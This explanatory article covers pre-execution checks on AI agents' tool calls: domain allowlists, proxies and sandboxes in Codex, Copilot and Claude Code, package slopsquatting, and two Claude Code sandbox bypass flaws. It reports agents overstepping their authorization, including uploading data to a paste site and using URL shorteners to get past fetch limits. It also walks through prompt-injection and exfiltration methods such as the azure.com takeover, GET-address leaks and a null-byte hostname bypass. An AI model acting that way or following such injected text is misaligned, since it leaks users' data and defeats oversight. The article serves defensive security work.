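# Checking an AI Agent's Tool Calls Before They Run: Domain Allowlists and Vetting of Generated Code

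## What an agent's tool call is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model reads a task, picks a tool, receives the result and continues until it has an answer. Its tools may search the web, edit files, query a database or run commands on a computer. To use a tool, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that holds the tool's name and arguments. Many of these calls run code or send data to other computers, so companies that build agents add checks before the calls run. One common check restricts which internet domains the agent's traffic may reach. Another inspects code or commands, which the model has often just written, before they run.

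### From request to action

Suppose an office worker has a private file, `salaries.csv`, and asks an agent to install pandas (a Python library for working with tables) and then to write and run a short script that averages the salaries by department. The model might produce three tool calls. In the format that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses, they look like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "bash",
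 "input": {"command": "pip install pandas"}}

{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_2", "name": "bash",
 "input": {"command": "cat > average.py << 'EOF'\nimport pandas as pd\ndata = pd.read_csv('salaries.csv')\nprint(data.groupby('department')['salary'].mean())\nEOF"}}

{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_3", "name": "bash",
 "input": {"command": "python average.py"}}
```

The `bash` tool takes a command line and runs it. The first call downloads and installs the library. The second writes three lines of Python into a file named `average.py` (each `\n` stands for a line break), and the third runs that file. The example in *Bash tool*, Anthropic's documentation page, splits a similar job into the same three steps.

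When the model emits this text, nothing has yet happened on the worker's computer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application around the model extracts the arguments, carries out the operation and sends the result back with the next request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow, apart from details of format. The call contains a name, JSON arguments and a `call_id` that links the later result to it, and the developer's application executes the code.

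A tool call can be checked after the model emits it and before it runs, but the developer does not always control that step. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and a call to one of them has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives a record of it. The developer therefore relies on whatever checks Anthropic applies before those calls run.

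### Who or what makes a call harmful

The causes fall into three groups in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*: user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers.

A user can do harm on purpose or through carelessness. The office worker may ask the agent to send a friend the salary file, which the worker has no right to. Or the worker may ask the agent to clean up the folder without understanding that the command deletes everything in it.

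The model can also do damage that nobody asked for, typically as a shortcut to finishing the task. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but its browser tool could only cite a web address, so the agent uploaded the data to a public paste site without authorization. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

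Outside attackers mostly use prompt injection, in which they put text in material the agent reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A cell in `salaries.csv` could contain an instruction to send the file somewhere. Other attacks don't require deceiving the model. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, also tested tools that do more than is stated in their descriptions, and repositories with hostile code that runs when the agent starts the test suite. A malicious copy of pandas would work the same way, and the model's call would still be `pip install pandas`.

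Many attackers want exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The paste-site upload was also exfiltration, although nobody had planned a theft.

The groups can overlap, as they did in an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee launched Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with it. The prompt contained an instruction, placed among routine setup steps, to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude exfiltrated the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instruction, but it arrived through the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect.

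### Lists, and the route out of the machine

Most checks on traffic use a list. A denylist blocks what it names and permits everything else, so it is weak against exfiltration because an attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars. A domain allowlist avoids that problem by letting the agent's traffic reach only the internet domains it names, but someone has to predict which domains legitimate work will require.

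Prediction is hard for commands as well as for domains. Anthropic advises developers to prefer allowlists for shell commands because blocklists are easy to bypass, and it gives a sample that permits nine commands. The sample would reject every call in the salary job, because `pip` and `python` aren't on the list and the middle call redirects text into a file, which the sample also forbids. Blocking a harmless action is called a false positive, and allowing a harmful one is called a false negative.

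The install command illustrates egress, the network traffic that leaves the environment where the agent's code runs. The installer first gets the package registry's network address from DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. This lookup is itself a message to another machine. The installer then opens a connection to that address, and TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, hides what passes over it. As Joos and Pradel point out, a package install and a theft of data both appear to anyone monitoring only the connections as a connection to some address on port 443.

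A proxy is a program that receives the agent's outgoing requests and decides whether to forward them. It recovers part of the missing information because the installer gives it the registry's domain name, which it compares with the allowlist. It still cannot read the contents of a request unless it decrypts TLS, which requires the agent's environment to trust the proxy's certificate. Anthropic chose not to decrypt traffic in Claude Code's built-in proxy, which decides based on the requested hostname alone. AgentBouncer's proxy decrypts traffic, so it can read the full web address and body of each request.

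These checks don't work if traffic can bypass the proxy. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security policies, prevents this with a firewall rule. The rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that does not go through the proxy, including traffic from programs that the agent's own programs have started. The proxy allows traffic only to a fixed list of 205 domains.

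### Three points of inspection

A check can examine the call and its arguments, the code or command before it runs, or the network connection as it opens. For the salary job, each point offers different material:

| Step | In the call | In the code | At the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install pandas | The package's name | The package's source, if someone fetches and scans it | The registry's hostname |
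| Write `average.py` | The whole script, as text | Imports, function calls, file names | Nothing, since no connection opens |
| Run `average.py` | The name of a file | The script as it now stands on disk | Nothing, unless the script or the library contacts a server |

A program that checks a tool call before it runs can read the whole request, including any message body that TLS will later encrypt. Several coding products let users add a hook here that can block the call. A check here can also apply rules about what an action means. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100. A network filter allows the request because the payment service is an approved host, but a rule on the call's arguments blocks it.

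A tool call's arguments only describe an action. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, note that a check on a file-reading call examines the path as the model wrote it, but the operating system opens the file that path resolves to, and an alias can make that a different file. The gap between description and action is much wider for `python average.py`, because the call contains nothing about what the script does. Bühler and colleagues describe a helper script that reads a user's SSH keys (the credentials for logging in to other machines) and uploads them. The agent's log then contains one command and none of the files or hosts involved. *Kairos* (2026) states that monitors at this layer "see only the actions an agent declares".

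Joos and Pradel gave an agent a tool called `validate_patch`, which performed the advertised validation but also silently deleted a system file of group passwords. Fixed rules on tool calls allowed the deletion and refused seven harmless calls. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged each call and prevented the deletion, but only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls and the agent never reached the malicious one.

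The script in the second call can be inspected before the third call runs it. Static analysis means examining code for problems without running it. Its lightest form is linting, which reports syntax errors, style faults and some risky patterns. An analyzer often begins by parsing the program into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure so that a checker can inspect it piece by piece. The tree for `average.py` contains one import, a call that reads `salaries.csv`, and a line that prints averages. A rule could block any script that imports a networking module or opens files outside the project folder.

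`average.py` would correctly pass both rules. But `read_csv` accepts web addresses as well as file names, so a script with the same single import could contact a server. If the script assembled the address from pieces as it ran, the tree would contain only the pieces. Checking the script also doesn't cover the source code of pandas or anything a package does during installation. Finally, `average.py` may change between the check and the third call, which runs whatever the file contains at that moment.

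**A check on connections** examines what programs actually do. It works the same way whether the script, the pandas library or a subprocess opened the connection, provided that all of them must use the proxy. Its weakness is that it has little information. The salary script in the third call has no reason to contact anyone, but an allowlist that admits the package registry for the first call normally still admits it during the third. The hostname also doesn't show what a request carries.

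Singh and Srinivasa tested that last problem with an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The agent's tools had no network access, so a separate program on the host, called a mediator, delivered the requests that a guard had approved. An injected instruction told the agent to send a file containing a secret to the same service. Without the mediator, they observed no harm from any attack, but legitimate uploads also failed, so only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in their pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. Adding the mediator made the uploads work again, but it also delivered the secrets. They next had the mediator reject any message that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. This didn't disrupt harmless work, but two attacks in the larger set still succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

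The tests were small and used one model and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, so the rates mean little. The results are still a sound counterexample, and Singh and Srinivasa summarize the lesson as "destination authorization is not payload authorization."

A connection check cannot stop a script from deleting `salaries.csv`. The usual protection against local damage is a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks that the code inside it can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits on shell commands and on every program they start. By default, such a command can write only inside the working folder but can read most of the computer. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system until it gained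 network access. In the salary job, the script has to read `salaries.csv`, so the sandbox has to rely on its network limits to keep the data from leaving.

Joos and Pradel's own system works at this level, though with less rigid rules. It holds each system call (the operation by which a program opens a file, starts another program or makes a connection) until a stored rule or a model reviewer allows it. A model reviewer is a second language model or classifier that checks a proposed action before it takes place. Across 340 attacks, the system cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. On tasks without an attack, it made 0.25% of tool calls fail and added 47 seconds to each task.

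### Why the checks sit outside the model

The model itself can refuse a bad call, and current models often do. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5 to 6%, which is the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep trying.

A model that recognizes an attack may still carry out the call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested models with forged claims of authority. In 25 of 509 cases where a model carried out the call, the same response also stated that the claim was forged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did not carry out the call once they had detected the forgery.

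A proxy that compares a hostname with a list doesn't read the conversation, so no text in a spreadsheet can persuade it. A model reviewer also sits outside the agent, but it can err as any model can. Uchibeke tested whether a check outside the agent resists persuasion by holding a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy 74.6% of attempts succeeded, and under the strictest policy none of 879 did. However, the strictest policy granted the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the policy engine that enforced these rules. The contest shows that people could persuade the model without changing the engine's decision, but it is much weaker evidence of how a policy loose enough for real banking would perform.

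Running a check outside the model is also not enough by itself. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies to tool calls the three classical requirements for a reference monitor, a component in operating-system security that approves or refuses every access. Every call must pass through the monitor, the agent must be unable to alter it, and its rules must be simple enough for people to analyze and test. An allowlist stored in the salary job's working folder would fail the second requirement, since the agent can write there. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends running enforcement in independent services so that the rules hold even when an attacker controls the model's planning.

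Ordinary settings can undo the first requirement. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A command that fails inside the sandbox may also run again outside it if the user approves. Anthropic provides settings that turn both behaviors off. Before each agent starts, the evaluation in *Permission Denied* tests the configuration with probes that attempt every forbidden operation, try known ways around the restrictions, and confirm that permitted operations still work.

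## OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot: which domains a cloud coding agent may reach

OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can both work on the vendor's servers instead of the developer's computer. The agent receives a copy of a repository (a project's files and their history), edits and tests the code, and can offer the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes for people to review. Most of these jobs, like the salary job, involve installing packages, so both vendors had to decide how long the package registry should stay reachable. By default, Codex allows network access while it installs packages and cuts it off before the agent starts. Copilot keeps the registries reachable throughout and blocks most other domains.

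### Codex installs first, then disconnects

A Codex task runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the repository. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the task begins with a setup phase that has full internet access. The developer can write a setup script, or Codex can install the dependencies itself if the project uses a common package manager such as pip or npm. The model starts work in the agent phase, when internet access is off unless the developer has turned it on.

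Developers can give the setup script secrets, such as the password for a private registry. Codex removes them before the agent phase, so an injected instruction can't get the agent to read them from its environment. Ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, so a key stored in one doesn't have this protection. If the setup script copies a secret into a file, the agent can probably read it there too. Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. Anything a bad package leaves behind during setup could therefore end up in a colleague's task.

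Some jobs also need the network during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three preset lists of allowed domains. "None" is empty, and "Common dependencies" has 71 domains, including those of Docker, GitHub, and the main package registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm). The developer can add domains to either list. "All" allows every domain.

Several of the 71 entries cover far more than a package registry. One is `azure.com`, which belongs to Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone who rents a machine there can give it a name ending in `azure.com`. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an attacker can use this in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. An instruction in a GitHub issue led Codex to download and run a program that connected to a machine he had rented and gave him control of the container. He reported this to OpenAI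 on June 10, 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. The security company PromptArmor wrote in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) that the attack still worked in May 2026, and `azure.com` is still on the list.

Rehberger recommends a custom list of the exact hosts a project needs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes stricter matching rules for the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer. A plain entry matches only that exact host, and subdomains require a wildcard. The same rule in the cloud would have stopped Rehberger's connection, but it would also require a longer list, since registries often serve their files from subdomains. Network access in the local version is off by default, but a developer who turns it on without also enabling the proxy feature gets unrestricted access.

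### What a read-only rule stops

OpenAI also lets developers limit the agent to three HTTP methods, the types of request a program can send to a web server. GET fetches data, HEAD fetches only the headers that describe it, and OPTIONS checks what the server supports. With the limit on, Codex blocks POST, PUT, PATCH, DELETE and other methods, which programs normally use to send or change data.

The limit is useful because many permitted sites accept uploads. An agent that can reach `github.com` with any method could post the salary file there as a comment if it had an account. With GET alone, it could not post the file, but pip would still work because it downloads packages with GET. When OpenAI launched the feature in June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison called the restriction wise in *Codex agent internet access*, since any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data.

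But a GET request can carry data out too, because the sender chooses the address. A script could request a page whose address ends in an employee's name and salary. Even if the page doesn't exist, the server's log would record both. Sending a long file would take many requests, and the attacker would need access to the logs of a server on a permitted domain. That access is easy to get if the domain belongs to a company that rents out servers or storage. Rehberger found this kind of leak in ChatGPT, which could load images from an Azure storage domain. According to Willison's summary in *The Summer of Johann*, an attacker could create a storage account there, turn on its logs and collect private data from the image requests.

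Enforcing the rule is also harder than checking a hostname, because TLS hides the HTTP method from a proxy that doesn't decrypt the request. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the read-only mode in the command-line version of Codex turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying connections, because the proxy cannot check whether encrypted traffic only reads data.

### Copilot keeps the registries open

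Copilot's firewall and its recommended allowlist are both on by default. The list includes package registries for about a dozen programming languages, operating-system package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and hosts that supply browsers for automated testing. The agent can also always reach the GitHub hosts it needs for its work.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then add the domain to the allowlist if the job needs it, or notice that something tried to send data out. Copilot gives no such warning when data leaks through an allowed domain.

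Repository administrators originally controlled these settings. In April 2026, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced controls for whole organizations. An organization's administrators can now turn the firewall and the recommended list on or off across all repositories, add entries that apply to every repository, and stop repository administrators from adding their own. By default, each repository's administrators still make these choices.

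A custom entry can be a domain, which also allows its subdomains, or a URL, which allows only that path and the paths below it. An organization could therefore allow access to one project's folder on an internal server without allowing access to the rest.

GitHub documents several limits:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It does not cover the setup steps, or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If a team connects an MCP server that can fetch web pages, an injected instruction could use it to reach a domain that the firewall would block.
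- It works only inside the environment that GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, provides.
- Sophisticated attacks may get around it, and GitHub advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

Copilot code review, a related agent that comments on pull requests, got the firewall by default in July 2026. Self-hosted runners, which are the customer's own machines, don't support the firewall, and reviews there continue without it (GitHub, 2026). In the same release, the reviewer began reading its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. As a result, someone who proposes a change can also propose instructions for the agent that will review it. On a self-hosted runner, Copilot's firewall would not limit where the agent could send data under those instructions.

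Agentic Workflows, a separate GitHub product, has a stricter design. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the product's default allowlist admits only basic infrastructure, and the developer adds the registries for each language the project uses. An optional setting decrypts HTTPS traffic so that the firewall can filter by URL path.

### The salary job under both policies

Suppose `salaries.csv` is in the repository. The table shows what the network rules allow in each case, though a server may still reject a request. The middle column is a common alternative to the Codex default.

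| Action | Codex default: agent offline | Codex: common dependencies, read-only methods | Copilot default: recommended allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs pandas | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |
| The agent writes and runs `average.py` | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The script posts the file to an unlisted domain | Refused | Refused | Refused, with a warning |
| The script posts the file to a listed domain | Refused | Refused | Permitted |
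| The script puts salaries in a GET address on a listed domain | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |
| A package sends the file anywhere during setup | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Under the Codex default, the job works only if the setup phase has already installed pandas. If the agent finds partway through the task that it needs another library, it can't download it. But the salary file can't be sent out directly over the network once the agent starts. Copilot completes all three calls without preparation, but data could leave through any host on its list. PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of attack on Claude Cowork, where files were sent to an attacker's account through Anthropic's API, which was permitted.

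Both designs are weakest during setup. A malicious package can do harm then, and in Codex the secrets are also present. A prompt injection can't easily do harm at that stage because the model isn't running yet.

### What a permitted registry lets in

An allowlist entry for PyPI admits every package on PyPI. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish there or on npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Installing a Python package can also run its publisher's code. In one well-known attack on users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, a malicious package on PyPI took the name of one of PyTorch's dependencies. It stole SSH keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard install command.

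In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether agents notice such dangers by planting attacks in the ordinary setup files of small projects and asking agents to install the dependencies. The test covered nine combinations of model and product, including the command-line versions of Codex and Copilot. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything, because by the time of a later warning, the package's code may already have run.

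When a project's manifest contained a package name with two letters swapped, the agents caught the error in all 270 runs. They sometimes missed less obvious variants, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Cursor's agent installed these in 28 of 30 runs, while the three Codex models did so in 2 of 90.

They were much worse at spotting untrusted sources. When the instructions pointed to an unknown registry on an outside domain, the Codex models installed from it in all 30 runs. Both models in Copilot refused every time, which Bagmar and Saraf attribute to Copilot's system prompt. But when a line in the requirements file named a hostile registry, Copilot caught it in 3 of 20 runs and Codex in 9 of 30. None of the nine combinations refused a package version with a published vulnerability.

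A domain allowlist has nearly the opposite strengths. It blocks a download from an unknown outside registry however convincing the instructions are, but it admits a misspelled or vulnerable package from PyPI. An allowlist and an attentive model would therefore make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well if the allowlist applied when packages are installed. In both cloud products it doesn't apply during setup, when a project's listed dependencies are normally installed, so a hostile registry named in the requirements file would be reachable.

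### Packages registered under invented names

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the install just fails. But an attacker can ask a model many coding questions, collect the package names it invents and register malicious packages under those names, which is known as slopsquatting. If another user's model later invents one of those names, the user installs the attacker's code from a permitted registry.

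The rates in the main study of the problem are now out of date. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

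Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, and in November checked the names against the live registries. He counted a name as absent only if two separate lookups failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also removed correct import statements that look like errors because a package and its module have different names. The share of package mentions with absent names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are about the same as those of the commercial models of 2024, but the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest.

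These rates probably overstate the risk for a capable agent, because Churilov tested only single answers, while an agent can search the registry or react to a failed install. The risk can be higher with small models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the prompt, cut this to 11.5%.

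Made-up package names are most useful to an attacker when many models produce them. All five models that Churilov tested produced the same 104, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. An attacker can't register every name, because PyPI prohibits some and four of the npm names are in a namespace that only its owner can use.

**Attackers have made little visible use of this so far.** Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as packages within about six months. Churilov could confirm malware in only one, though he did not inspect the contents of most. His list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. The published names were registered no more often than the others, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries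 removed it.

Checking that a package exists before installing it fails when someone has registered the name, which is the dangerous case. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run locally and found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check passed these packages, but a second classifier caught them using features of the name and the package's registry entry.

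Bagmar and Saraf found that warnings in the prompt help only against the dangers they mention. In a small test with Codex, their most specific prompt raised detection of the hidden registry from 0% to 93% but never led a model to reject a vulnerable version. A fixed check of the name, source and version before each install closed most of the gap. Organizations that use Copilot can restrict the agent's own installs more bluntly by turning off the recommended list and admitting only an internal registry of approved packages. A package with an invented name then fails to install even if an attacker has registered that name on PyPI, as long as the internal registry doesn't automatically fetch missing packages from PyPI.

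## Claude Code: two errors in a domain filter

Unlike the Codex and Copilot cloud agents, Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer, next to saved credentials and other projects, so a faulty allowlist can expose much more than one repository. The network filter in its sandbox had two serious flaws during its first six months. Both were small mistakes in Anthropic's own code, and the operating system's isolation worked as designed.

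### How a command reaches the network

The sandbox is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, Claude's shell commands have no direct route to the internet. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the real network. macOS blocks all connections except the one to the sandbox's proxy. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox.

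If the agent in the salary job runs `pip install pandas`, pip sends its request to the proxy, because Claude Code has put the proxy's address in environment variables that most download tools read. The proxy checks the registry's hostname against the developer's lists of allowed and denied domains before it opens the connection.

Some programs, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore those variables. According to Anthropic, these programs can't connect at all, even to an allowed host. Skipping the proxy therefore doesn't let a program bypass the filter.

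The allowlist starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the developer, but with `strictAllowlist` on it refuses instead. The mode that skips permission prompts allows every host that isn't on the denylist, unless the developer has turned on `strictAllowlist` or an administrator has locked the allowlist. The filter covers only shell commands, not Claude's web-fetching tool, MCP servers or hooks, which run outside the sandbox.

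The sandbox's file limits protect its network limit. Claude Code loads settings files that can define hooks, and a command that could edit those files could add a hook with open network access. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, shell startup files and Git hooks, even inside the project folder, where commands can otherwise write freely. The file limits also depend on the network limit, because sandboxed commands can read credential files by default and only the network limit stops them from sending those files out.

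### Why the limit should ignore intent

The best argument for such a limit is Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, in which an employee pasted in a malicious prompt and Claude sent out Amazon cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the rate doesn't predict how often other phishing attempts would succeed. But the reason for the failure applies beyond this prompt, because model-level defenses have nothing unusual to detect when an instruction comes through the user.

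Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that the only defenses that work in this situation are egress controls that block the upload regardless of the reason, and file limits that prevent access to the credentials.

The sandbox's default settings provide only part of that. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so a sandboxed command can read Amazon's credential file unless the developer has denied access to it. The upload would trigger a prompt about an unfamiliar domain, but the employee who had just trusted the script would answer it, and people who see many such prompts tend to approve them. With `strictAllowlist`, the employee no longer makes that decision.

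Anthropic has also added a way for developers to mask credentials, so that sandboxed commands get only a placeholder. The proxy swaps in the real value when a request goes to an approved host, so a script that sent the placeholder to an attacker would not expose the credential. The proxy has to decrypt TLS to make the swap, and the setting for that is still experimental.

### An empty list that allowed everything

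Claude Code's sandbox is built on the open-source library sandbox-runtime. In versions of the library before 0.0.16, an empty list of allowed domains turned the network restriction off, although according to the documentation it should have blocked all network access. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66479.

| Network setting | Before the fix | After the fix |
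|---|---|---|
| No network policy | Any host | Any host |
| A policy with an empty allowlist | Any host | No host |
| A policy that allows only `example.com` | Only `example.com` | Only `example.com` |

The library started a filtering proxy only if the list contained a domain. That was correct, since an empty list left nothing for the proxy to let through. But the library used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all, so a developer who allowed no domains got no protection. After the fix, any network policy turns on the restriction, and the proxy still runs only if the list contains a domain.

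A GitHub user called bendrucker was the first to report the flaw, raising it on GitHub on November 18, 2025. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found it independently and reported it to Anthropic three days later, with a demonstration in Claude Code. Accounts differ on who found it. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) credits Guan, while the official advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), thanks bendrucker. Guan himself attributes the discovery to another researcher, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

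Anthropic fixed the library on November 24 and released the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 on November 26. All earlier versions with the sandbox, which launched on October 20, were vulnerable.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as 1.8 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine and can cause only a limited loss of confidentiality. Neither fits a coding agent well, because a prompt injection can lead Claude to run an attacker's code even if the attacker has no account on the machine, and a developer who chose to block all traffic probably had something worth protecting.

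### One hostname with two readings

The second flaw affected allowlists with a wildcard entry, which permits every subdomain of a site. It was in the proxy's handling of SOCKS5, a general-purpose relay method. A SOCKS5 request can include the destination's hostname, and the proxy did not check that the name was well formed.

Guan found that a null byte in a hostname could defeat the filter. A null byte is a character with the value zero, and valid hostnames never contain one. The filter treated it like any other character and approved the name because its ending matched a wildcard entry. The operating system treated the null byte as the end of the name, so it dropped the approved ending and connected to a different host. Entries without a wildcard were not vulnerable to this because a name containing a null byte could not match them exactly.

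Exploiting either flaw required code running inside the sandbox, which an attacker could supply through a prompt injection or a malicious package. That code could then send out any data the sandbox let it read. Lyons lists cloud and GitHub credentials among the data at risk, along with anything available from internal services.

Sources also disagree about which version fixed this flaw. Guan gives 2.1.90, released in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the fix entered the library's public code on March 27 and shipped in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan doesn't dispute that timeline.

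Anthropic accidentally included a file in 2.1.88 that exposed Claude Code's source code, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that the company promptly withdrew the package. This probably explains the gap. Anthropic's *Changelog* skips that version and dates both 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 to April 1. Several of the 2.1.88 release notes preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88* also appear in the changelog under 2.1.89, which suggests that 2.1.89 replaced it. The first release with the fix was therefore 2.1.88, and the first one to remain available was most likely 2.1.89. Version 2.1.90 is safe either way.

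### The dispute over disclosure

Guan reported the second flaw on April 3 through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because its team had already found and fixed the problem. Guan published his research on May 20. He complained that Anthropic never told users. The second flaw had no CVE number or advisory when he published, and the first had a CVE only for the library. When he asked for one that covered Claude Code, Anthropic declined, saying "the root cause is in the library."

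Anthropic fixed both flaws quickly, and anyone could read the change in the public code, but few people who use Claude Code follow the code of a library inside it. The release notes for 2.0.55 mentioned only a change to the proxy's DNS lookups, and those for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 don't mention the hostname flaw. Anthropic does announce other security fixes in the same changelog, including three labeled "Security" in the notes for 2.1.113, from later in April.

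Guan is right that this left users without information they needed. An update fixes the flaw, but users also need to know to replace credentials that may already have leaked. He advises people who used a wildcard list on a machine with credentials to treat theft as possible throughout that period. He goes too far when he tells Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one." The file limits worked throughout, and the second flaw did not affect lists of exact names. His point holds best for the first flaw, because developers believed they had blocked all traffic and may have taken risks as a result.

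### How to match a hostname correctly

Anthropic's engineers draw a general lesson from their products: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." In a domain filter, that layer is mostly text comparison. A sound procedure takes seven steps:

1. Reject malformed names. A hostname should contain only letters, digits, hyphens and single dots, with at most 63 characters between dots and 253 in total. Names in other scripts have a standard encoding that meets this rule. This step stops the null-byte flaw.
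2. Normalize the name. Convert it to lower case and remove a final dot, which DNS permits. Do the same to the entries on the list, and use only the normalized name from here on.
3. Compare whole labels, which are the parts between the dots. An exact entry must match every label, and a wildcard must match every label after the asterisk. If the name is also on a denylist, refuse it.
4. Resolve the name once, and keep the addresses that DNS returns.
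5. Refuse private and local addresses unless the developer has listed them. These include the computer itself, machines on the internal network, and the metadata service from which programs on a cloud server can often obtain credentials.
6. Connect to an address that passed the check, without looking up the name again.
7. Refuse the request if any step fails or produces an unclear result.

Suppose an allowlist has one entry, `*.shop.test`, which should permit subdomains of `shop.test`. (The ending `.test` is reserved for testing.) The table contrasts the correct method, which compares domain labels, with two shortcuts that programmers sometimes use.

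| Requested name | Whole labels, after normalizing | Name ends with `shop.test` | Name contains `shop.test` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `img.shop.test` | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| `IMG.Shop.test.` | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| `shop.test` | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| `workshop.test` | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| `shop.test.other.test` | Refuse | Refuse | Permit |

The correct method splits `img.shop.test` into three labels and compares them with the entry from the right. `test` and `shop` match, and the asterisk covers `img`. In `workshop.test`, `test` matches but `workshop` doesn't match `shop`, so the method rejects the name. The shortcut permits `workshop.test` because its last nine characters are the same, although a stranger could own that domain. The second row is a false positive for both shortcuts, since capital letters and a final dot don't change which host a name refers to.

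A filter can also check for the ending `.shop.test`, including the leading dot. This handles the last three rows correctly, but it does not catch a name that the operating system will cut short, so the check for malformed names has to come first.

Whether `*.shop.test` also covers `shop.test` is a matter of definition, and products differ on similar points. For example, a plain entry such as `shop.test` covers subdomains in Copilot but not in the local version of Codex, so a list copied from one to the other matches different domains.

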